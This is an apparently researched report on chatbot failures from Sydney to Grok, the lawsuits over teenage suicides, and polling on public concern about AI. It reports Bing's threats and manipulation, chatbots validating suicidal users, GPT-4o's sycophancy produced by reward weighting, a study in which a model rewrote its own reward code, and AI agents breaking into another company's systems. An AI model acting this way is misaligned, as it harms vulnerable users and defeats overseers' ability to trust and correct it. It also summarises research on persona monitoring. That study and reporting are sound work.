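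Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who had written a book on how the press turned against technology companies, blamed journalists for most of the damage. Writing for the website Techdirt in April 2023, she accused the mass media of making "AI doomerism" mainstream and argued that the panic was out of control. She thought reporters repeated extreme predictions from a small group of people because fear attracts readers, and gave too little space to researchers who disagreed.

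Roose's story partly fits this description. The Times headlined the transcript with the chatbot's wish to be alive, and he ended the column with a feeling that AI had "crossed a threshold". But he also wrote that the chatbot was not sentient and could not carry out its fantasies, and readers could check the whole conversation. The threats were real outputs of a product with millions of people on its waiting list, unlike the central event in the coverage of Facebook's negotiating bots, which had not happened. Weiss-Blatt's complaint applies better to the conclusions people drew from such stories than to the decision to report them.

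### Sydney in later research on personas

In February 2023 Gwern predicted that the Sydney character would outlast Microsoft's chatbot. Developers trained new models on text from the web, which now contained thousands of articles, screenshots and jokes about a chatbot with that name and manner. Future models would learn the character from this text, and a suitable prompt might bring it back. Microsoft could remove the name from its own data, but other companies would have to do the same to keep their models from learning it.

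Some signs of this have appeared. In 2024 Gwern noted reports that Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's Copilot had produced manipulative or threatening messages in a similar style. That August, Roose wrote that chatbots from several companies seemed to dislike him. A Meta model answered a question about him with a long tirade that ended by saying it hated him. Researchers he consulted suspected that the models had learned from the many articles linking him to the restrictions on Sydney. These reports are anecdotal, and asking a chatbot about a feud may itself prompt it to continue the feud.

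*Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 experiment by Cameron Tice and colleagues, gives the general idea better support. They trained language models on different mixtures of text about AI. Extra documents about AI systems that misbehave made the models choose harmful actions more often in a test, while extra documents about AI systems that behave well reduced the rate from 45 percent to 9 percent. The result makes the worry plausible, but the models were small and the researchers wrote many of the documents for the experiment, so it does not measure how much the real coverage of Sydney affected any chatbot.

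Researchers also use Sydney as an example of an unstable persona (a persona is the character that a model presents to its users). Willison (2024), the programmer who had published the *Avatar* argument, called the case "Our First Encounter With Manipulative AI" in *Notes from Bing Chat*. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, cites Bing's threats and manipulation in its introduction as a reason for the work, along with a more recent failure of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok.

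Their method looks for a trait inside the model instead of waiting for it to appear in conversation. The researchers instruct a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then to avoid it. They record the model's internal activity in both cases and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds roughly to the trait. Adding more of the malice direction makes the model nastier. Developers can also measure the direction to detect when a conversation is going wrong, or to predict when training data will push the model towards the trait. The researchers did the same for flattery and for making things up. They tested the method on two small open models, and it cannot show what happened inside Bing because Microsoft and OpenAI have never given outsiders access to Bing's internal workings.

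*The Assistant Axis*, which Christina Lu, Jack Gallagher and colleagues published in January 2026, comes closer to the conditions of Roose's conversation. The researchers had three open models play 275 characters and found that the characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled an ordinary helpful assistant. In long simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant when helping with programming, but drifted away when users confided in them emotionally or asked them to reflect on their own nature. The further they drifted, the more likely they were to give harmful answers. Keeping the models' internal activity within its normal range along this one dimension reduced harmful answers by roughly half, with little loss of ability.

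Roose had spent an hour asking an insufficiently trained model about its hidden self. The 2026 result suggests that Microsoft was right to suspect long conversations, but the subject may have mattered as much as the length. A limit of five exchanges would have protected users from the drift, though it would also have interrupted longer conversations about harmless subjects.

People are still writing about Sydney, and Gwern's *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory* lists several items from 2026. But most research on personas probably began for a more practical reason, which is that every company selling a chatbot needs its character to stay consistent. *Persona Vectors* cites Grok as well as Bing, and its method would work without either example. Sydney was an early, well-documented case in which the character itself was the failure. The chatbot could search the web, answer in good English and recommend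 a rake, but people did not want it to talk to them the way it did.

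## Chatbot failures from 2023 to 2026: deaths, flattery and Grok

Kevin Roose lost a night's sleep after talking with Sydney. Almost six weeks after his column about it appeared, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man whose chatbot had told him that he loved it more than his wife. Since then, several families have blamed chatbots for a relative's death, and companies have had to defend themselves in court.

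### A death in Belgium

La Libre called the man Pierre to protect his family. He was a health researcher in his thirties with two children, and he had become extremely anxious about climate change. For six weeks he confided in Eliza, a character on an app from the startup Chai Research. His widow found the conversations and showed them to the newspaper. In them, Eliza professed jealous love for him and did not challenge him when he talked of sacrificing himself so that AI could save the planet. His widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot.

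Outsiders can't confirm that, because Pierre was already in distress. Chai's responsibility for the design is clearer. The app ran on a freely available language model, and one of Chai's founders told Vice the company had made the model more emotional and engaging. Chai then added a message offering help to users who mentioned suicide, but Vice still got harmful answers when it tested the app.

A Belgian minister called the death a serious precedent, and a group of academics published an open letter about manipulative AI. No lawsuit seems to have followed. The European Commission had already proposed banning some kinds of manipulation in its 2021 draft of the AI Act, so the death can't have prompted that rule. News of the death broke in the same week as the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. The pause letter may have drawn attention away from the death, as people who make the distraction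 argument would expect, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Character.AI and the first American lawsuit

Character.AI lets users talk to characters that they or others have invented. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, had worked on LaMDA at Google. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life after becoming attached to one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that they had offered children a dangerous product, and that the character had drawn her son into sexual conversations and away from his family.

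Character.AI said it was heartbroken and announced new protections. In court, it argued that the constitutional right to free speech covered its chatbot's output. Google said it had no part in running the app. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to continue. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the output as protected speech, and she let Garcia rely on product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods.

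This approach avoids much of the difficulty that Scherer saw in Tay's case, where thousands of strangers might each have taught the chatbot a little. Garcia needed to show that the chatbot's design was defective and had contributed to her son's death, but she did not need to trace where it had learned its behavior.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury considered the question. By then Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations. Kentucky sued the company the same month. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* points out that the law firm representing the state had played a leading role in lawsuits over opioids and social media addiction.

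### The Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, at 16, after confiding in ChatGPT for months. He had first used it for schoolwork. The Raines allege that ChatGPT came to validate his despair and discouraged him from talking to his mother, and that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but no one acted on them. They argue, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" because it encouraged whatever Adam expressed. They also allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

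OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it. It also said that he had bypassed its safeguards by claiming to be writing about a fictional character, and that he had broken its terms of use. These last two points resemble Microsoft's first response to Tay, which also blamed users, though that argument is harder to make about a boy in distress than about pranksters on 4chan.

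OpenAI's point about Adam's history is more serious. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group that large, some people will die whatever a chatbot writes, so a death after long use does not by itself show that the chatbot contributed. Whether it did depends largely on the transcripts and on whether a safer design would probably have changed what happened.

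Other families soon filed similar claims. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reported that seven suits in November 2025 alleged OpenAI had released the model GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". In February 2026 a California court put twelve cases under common management, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among them. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families, explains in *Case Update* that the cases share questions of law and fact about whether GPT-4o was defective.

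The families were still waiting for an answer on December 1, 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the newest plaintiffs, including the father of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon. OpenAI also faces a federal suit over two deaths, which a judge refused to dismiss or pause in April, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

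### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT to flatter

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own good. An update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made it widely known. Users posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business plans and supporting a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

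Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so it played no part in his death. His parents blame an earlier version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI responded to the flattery by restoring an earlier version. Withdrawing the update therefore did not settle whether the model had already been too agreeable before it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

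An example with invented numbers shows how changing the weights alone can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer gets 8 points from the main signal and 3 from users, while a flattering one gets 5 from the main signal and 9 from users. If users' ratings count for a tenth of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 5.4. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 5.5. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever users' ratings count for more than a third.

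OpenAI thinks something like this happened. Several changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot test it.

The tests before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI's automatic tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics looked good.

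Many users still preferred GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, they protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Why both fields claim the problem

Safety researchers see sycophancy as the result of a reward that omits something the designers want. Facebook's negotiating bots drifted from English for the same reason, but people noticed at once because the messages were gibberish. Flattery is harder to catch because the people it misleads give it good ratings. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people comparing two answers sometimes preferred a convincing, flattering one to a correct one. The next year another Anthropic team trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat at, beginning with flattery about politics. The model then altered the code that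 calculated its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, without being trained to do so. The rate is tiny, but it suggests that a model that learns to flatter people can go on to cheat in more serious ways.

Researchers concerned with present harms can use the same facts to ask who benefits from an agreeable chatbot and who gets hurt. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal quarrel with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make up, yet they trusted the chatbot more. A company that wants people to return has a reason not to fix the flattery, and lonely or ill users are likely to be harmed most.

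OpenAI's account supports both readings. The company's reward signals produced behavior it did not want, and its managers released the model after some of its testers had expressed doubts. The proposed remedies differ more than the diagnoses do, because better reward signals would not entitle injured users to compensation, and engineers would still have to work out how to measure flattery even if users could sue.

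### Grok and the comparison with Tay

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. In June 2025 Musk complained that it repeated the views of established news media, and he promised to change it. xAI then added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could support them. A few days later, on July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white hatred.

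Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, in effect calling it sycophantic. On July 12 xAI apologized for "horrific behavior" and blamed a change to the software around the language model, not the model itself. xAI said the change had given Grok outdated instructions for 16 hours, telling it not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok tended to answer hateful posts in the same spirit.

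| | Tay, 2016 | Grok, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Disputed: a copying command, the training data or learning from users | Instructions from the company, by xAI's own account |
| **First explanation** | A coordinated attack by users | A chatbot too willing to obey users |
| **What the company did next** | Withdrew Tay for good after a second failure | Launched a new version of Grok the next day |
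| **Official response** | No known penalty or lawsuit | A Turkish court order blocking some posts, a Polish minister's promise to complain to the European Commission, and later European investigations |

Outsiders could check more of xAI's explanation than of Microsoft's. xAI had begun publishing Grok's instructions after May 2025, when the chatbot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. People could see that xAI had added the line about political incorrectness and then removed it on July 8. They could not confirm that outdated software was the whole cause, and xAI said little in its explanation about Musk's wish for a less restrained chatbot. Unlike Microsoft, which had failed to foresee what strangers would do to Tay, xAI had deliberately made its chatbot more likely to offend.

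Because of that decision, the ethics researchers' usual criticism that companies are responsible for what they choose to release applies more strongly to Grok than it did to Tay. The safety researchers' concern also applies, because a few sentences of instructions changed Grok's behavior far more than xAI says it intended.

The penalties were still modest. Less than a week after the posts, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for three competitors. European regulators later investigated Grok over antisemitic content and sexualized images, including fake nudes (Fortune, 2026). The images probably did more than the Hitler posts to prompt official action, because they showed real people who could complain. In Lee Luda's case, the regulator had likewise punished the misuse of private messages and not the slurs.

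### Florida and then eight more states sue OpenAI

Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in the spring of 2026, according to a review of AI litigation by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The attorney general filed a civil suit in June, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued on October 14. The eight states filed separately but shared lawyers and long passages of text (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

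The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, violence and suicide, giving dangerous medical advice, and collecting children's data. The states also describe sycophancy as a deliberate way to keep people using ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of the April update as a mistake. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI did not intend the extreme sycophancy but benefited from a milder form.

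The Raines have to connect ChatGPT's design to one boy's death, while a state suing under consumer protection law can argue that OpenAI misled buyers about risks it knew of. The state's claim may be easier to prove, although it would leave the cause of any particular death undecided.

OpenAI responded that it had built age-specific protections and wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It also said that its model for teenagers limits content about self-harm and violence, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. That average is weak evidence about the heaviest users, who are the subject of most of the lawsuits. OpenAI introduced the teenage version in August 2026, and all the states' allegations may predate it, according to Fortune's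 *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, had just found that some of its protections did not work as intended.

Texas followed with its own suit on October 23. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to appoint an evaluator who must approve new models. Ken Paxton, the attorney general, was running for the US Senate with financial support from Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, and Texas had taken no action over Grok's fake nudes. Politics may also have influenced the earlier group. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out that seven of the eight states have Republican attorneys general. None of these state suits has produced a judgment yet.

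### Courts and legislatures after the deaths

Tay led to an apology, some company guidelines and, eventually, tests written by researchers, whereas the deaths led to action by lawmakers and courts within a few years. California's companion chatbot law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. It also lets injured people sue. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the law, cited Setzer's death, and Garcia campaigned for the bill, which is much more direct evidence of influence than a mention of Tay in a paper's introduction.

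In September 2025 Garcia and the Raines testified before the US Senate, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children. Senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors in October. Some of the pressure on companies had begun before the Raine case. Forty-four attorneys general wrote to technology companies about children and chatbots in August 2025, according to a review by the law firm Jenner & Block. Their letter, dated the day before the Raines filed suit, responded largely to a news report that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to flirt with children.

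The states also had experience suing technology companies. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta over social media in 2023, and the company agreed to an $18 billion settlement in August 2026. Another coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 and asked specifically about sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The deaths gave these officials and their outside lawyers identifiable victims, but many of the legal arguments already existed. In 2016 nobody had tried those arguments in a case about a chatbot, and the people Tay targeted had no comparable injury to sue over.

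In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and in November California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The case suggests that the most consequential failures no longer come only from chatbots. The eight states had already cited such agents in their complaints about ChatGPT and children. Idaho accused OpenAI of creating "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", and Iowa included a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. Some of the states' demands would also restrict AI models that improve themselves unless the models can be shown to align with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A state that accuses a company of lying about safety can pursue both AI ethics and AI safety concerns, because the same law covers false assurances about a teenager's chatbot and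 about an agent that escapes control.

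## Whether news coverage changed public concern

Lawmakers and judges could act on the deaths linked to chatbots whether or not most voters had heard of them. It is harder to show that chatbot failures changed public concern, because news coverage of AI would have to change after a failure and public opinion would have to change after the coverage. Researchers have measured both, but usually in separate studies, and they rarely timed those studies around chatbot failures.

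### Fear of losing control before Tay

The longest study of AI in the news, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), covers a period that ends around when the chatbot failures began. Fast and Horvitz searched every New York Times article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million in all, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers per paragraph to rate how optimistic it was about AI and mark any of 15 hopes and fears it expressed, such as better health care or humans losing control of AI.

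The share of articles that discussed AI rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. But the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. Worry about jobs also rose sharply.

Microsoft released Tay only two months before the data end, so it can't explain a rise that took years. Fast and Horvitz mention that the growth in coverage came after advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where AI researchers had discussed the long-term future of their field. (Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had co-chaired that project.) They also quote a 2015 article about the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Experts and celebrities had brought fears of losing control of AI into the newspaper before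 any of the well-known chatbots failed.

This trend rests on only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years, and a paragraph counted as a mention if just one of its three readers marked it. When the researchers checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. But using a program trained on the newspaper data, they found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015, so the trend was probably not limited to one newspaper's editors.

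### The language of danger before and after ChatGPT

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 with coverage in the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. A program identified the kind of situation each sentence about AI described. If a sentence said that artists were warning against AI images, for example, the program labeled it a warning and picked out who was warning and about what. Linguists also call these situations "frames", but they are much narrower than the frames Entman described.

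The researchers chose the labels related to danger and counted them. Two of the researchers also read 400 of the sentences, half from each period, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger. The ranges in the table give their separate results.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with some language of danger | 37.7% | 44.8% |
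| Danger sentences in which AI was the source | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Danger sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |
| Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence | about 1.9% | about 1.9% |

Coverage of AI grew tenfold according to the abstract, but a little over sixfold according to the monthly averages. Its tone also became more alarmed, and warnings tripled as a share of the labels.

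Much of the new alarm concerned near-term harms such as fraudulent emails and cheating on exams, and much of the rest was too vague to assign to either agenda. Artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, is closer to safety researchers' concerns. Its share of the coverage did not grow, but the number of articles that mentioned it rose from 15 to 100, so general news readers became much more likely to come across the idea.

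The data cannot show whether Bing's chatbot caused any of this change. The second period also includes the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement, and the researchers compared the language of whole half-years, not months. They also excluded sites that require a subscription, including the New York Times, which had published the most famous story about Sydney. Any influence of that story would therefore appear only in other outlets' articles.

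### Which risks the news emphasized

Near-term harms dominated in every study that sorted coverage by type of risk. Bruinsma and colleagues found 74 opinion articles about AI in leading Swedish newspapers between January 2000 and October 2023. Of these, 31 focused on a concrete, present risk, 11 focused on a hypothetical or existential one, and 32 were not mainly about risk. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT's release, but articles on near-term risks increased more. No politician or nonprofit representative wrote about long-term risks, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on them.

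Two of the Swedish articles appeared just after the Sydney affair. On February 18, 2023, the day after Microsoft limited Bing's conversations, the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten published an article that accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. According to the researchers' summary, its author was worried about ChatGPT, not Bing. Six days later the newspaper published another article, titled in translation "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". One of the researchers had helped write it, so a colleague classified it. The distraction argument had therefore reached the Swedish press a month before the pause letter.

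A much larger sample gives similar proportions. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers had the language model GPT-4o summarize every negative effect of AI in each article, and it found at least one in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by type of risk, and the model sorted the rest.

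Of the 16,312 articles, 50.6 percent reported societal risks, such as lost jobs and manipulated elections, and 32.9 percent reported legal risks and violations of rights, including discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent and environmental risks in 1.9 percent. These figures are approximate because the model often classified summaries differently from the researchers. The researchers kept only the six of the 12 categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the cases they had identified themselves.

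In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers used a different list of risks to examine news media in six countries, and compared American outlets by political leaning.

| Risk | Articles in left-leaning US outlets | Articles in right-leaning US outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use of AI | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
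| Economic, social and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination, a central subject of AI ethics, than left-leaning outlets did, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives. One of their examples was Google's Gemini, which had produced pictures of America's founding fathers as people of color in early 2024. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of color, and on a pregnant woman arrested after a facial recognition program wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect. Gemini's well-publicized failure drew attention to bias, but not to the kind that most researchers on the subject had been studying.

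When writing about unsafe AI systems, left-leaning outlets pointed to weak safeguards in chatbots, while right-leaning outlets pointed to the possible extinction of humanity. In the 27-country sample, existential risks appeared in 9.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-leaning ones.

People's dependence on AI and loss of control over their own decisions received the least coverage in the six countries, appearing in only 9.3 percent of the articles. This category is probably the closest match for the relationships people form with chatbots. But the sample ends in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, so it misses nearly all the coverage of the lawsuits over deaths.

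### Whether coverage peaked after launches or failures

None of these studies counted failures separately, so the evidence on what drives coverage is indirect. Most of it points to product launches and public debates. Ryazanov and colleagues searched 18 sites, and on most of them between half and three quarters of the AI articles after November 2022 mentioned ChatGPT. Bruinsma and colleagues describe another study, by Lu Xian and others, which found that English-language coverage of generative AI rose and fell with technical breakthroughs and policy debates.

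A failure can cause a burst of coverage. Choi and Hong collected an average of about 85 Korean articles a day on Lee Luda from the three days after Scatter Lab suspended the service. The average fell to about ten a day over the next three and a half weeks, even though the regulator was investigating and users were preparing to sue. There is less to report once a company withdraws a chatbot. Coverage of ChatGPT lasted much longer, probably because people kept using it and competitors kept responding to it.

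Tay, Galactica and the new Bing also all went wrong within ten days of their release, when reporters were already trying them out. A strange answer from an obscure program might have gone unnoticed, as the Indian tester's complaint about Sydney did in November 2022. Publicity for a new product therefore helps draw attention to its failure, and a count of articles would not show how much of the coverage was due to the launch and how much to the failure itself.

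### Opinion polls before 2023

Almost no polls were conducted close enough before and after Tay's release to show an effect. Measuring one would require a survey from early 2016 and another from that spring or summer with the same question. In 2016, Fast and Horvitz observed that polls on AI were recent and that nobody had repeated them over time.

Monmouth University asked Americans in 2015 and again in January 2023 how worried they were that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, which is one of the few comparisons that span Tay's release. A larger share was worried in 2023. The comparison cannot isolate Tay's effect, because AlphaGo, LaMDA, ChatGPT, the false story about Facebook's bots, and several popular films and television series about machines also appeared in those eight years. Some of the increase came before Sydney, which did not become news until February 2023.

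It is hard to measure whether coverage of Facebook's bots or Lee Luda changed public concern. The press ran the Facebook shutdown story for about a week in the summer of 2017, so measuring its effect would have required polling people just before and just after that week. For Lee Luda, the polling would also have had to take place in South Korea.

### The jump in concern in 2023

The best repeated survey question for early 2023 comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. Pew asks American adults how they feel about AI becoming more common in everyday life. They can answer that they are mainly concerned, mainly excited, or both in equal measure.

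| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came between the 2022 and 2023 polls. Pew conducted the first of these in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the second from July 31 through the first days of August. In less than eight months, the more concerned group grew by 14 percentage points, mostly at the expense of the group with mixed feelings.

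A change in wording probably does not explain the jump. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that in 2021 Pew referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. But the results for 2021 and 2022 are almost identical, so the jump came a year after the wording changed.

The timing fits agenda-setting, since opinion shifted in the same months that coverage multiplied and became more alarmed, but it is weak evidence that Sydney caused the shift. To isolate Sydney's effect, a pollster would have had to ask the same question at the start of February and again before OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14. The period between the Pew polls also included the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and other warnings that spring, and the first months in which millions of people used ChatGPT. In mid-March, only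 58 percent of American adults had heard of ChatGPT, according to another Pew survey. Fewer had probably heard about a columnist's conversation with Sydney, a less popular chatbot.

Personal experience is the rival explanation for public concern about AI. McCombs and Shaw could largely set such experience aside in 1968, but by the summer of 2023, a student or an office worker could become worried about AI by trying it.

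The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is closer to the subject of the LaMDA affair. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to animals and AI, used it to ask Americans about AI that might have feelings, once in 2021 and twice in 2023. By 2023 people attributed more of a mind to AI, showed more moral concern for it and felt more threatened by it. Blake Lemoine made his claim between those years, but ChatGPT also came out in that period and could talk about its own nature to anyone who asked.

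YouGov, a British polling company, has repeatedly asked two relevant questions. According to Our World in Data, one is how worried working Americans are about automation of their own jobs, in a series that began in January 2021, and the other is whether robots will ever be more intelligent than people. Both are useful for tracking long trends, but the answers probably wouldn't change after a chatbot insulted someone, because a person can think Sydney was appalling without changing their mind about their job.

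### Why later failures moved opinion so little

After the jump in 2023, the share of people in Pew's more concerned group stayed between 50 and 52 percent for three years. In that time, Garcia and the Raines sued over their sons' deaths, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and Grok praised Hitler. If every widely reported failure made the public more worried about AI, that share should have kept rising.

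The question may miss the effect because it measures only which feeling is stronger. Someone who was more concerned than excited in 2023 and became far more worried after reading about Adam Raine would still give the same answer. New worry could also have offset a drop in concern as people became more familiar with AI.

Gallup's surveys showed a different trend, with attitudes to AI improving for two years and then worsening in 2026, especially among young adults. Semafor reported that nearly four in ten Americans said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Gallup conducted the 2026 survey in May, after the Raine case and the first wave of lawsuits against OpenAI. But almost eight in ten respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next decade, and that expectation is at least as likely as the legal cases to explain why young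 people's attitudes worsened. The British research organization GovAI had reviewed earlier surveys in *What does the public think about AI* and also found mixed evidence on whether attitudes were changing.

### Public opinion in 2026

By 2026 overall concern was high. Roser compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one, although the questions differed. In an Ipsos poll from October, 17 percent of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent "extremely good". Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast in a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, also from October. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 percent said the government had done too little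 to regulate AI in a summer survey by the University of Pennsylvania.

Many people say they worry about both kinds of risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned in September that future AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The 73 percent figure should also be read with some caution, because being "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen is a low bar. Quinnipiac also asked the question in a month when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and his warning about human extinction had drawn great public attention, neither of which had much to do with chatbots' conversations.

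News coverage alone doesn't easily explain why concern about AI differs by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. Yet right-leaning outlets had written somewhat more about existential risk up to 2024. The comparison is loose, since Republicans don't read only right-leaning outlets and the poll asked about AI risks in general. Still, it suggests that people's view of the party in power, or of the technology executives close to it, may matter more than how often their news sources mention a danger.

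The polls also provide little evidence about which research agenda people would favor. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that her team asks the public about general attitudes and would avoid a term such as "algorithmic bias". This is sensible, because many people would not understand the term, but someone who fears a biased hiring program and someone who fears extinction can then give Pew the same answer. These questions also do not make people choose between AI and problems such as inflation or crime, as McCombs and Shaw's question would, so a person can report concern about AI and still rank it far below other problems.

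### The distraction argument in detail

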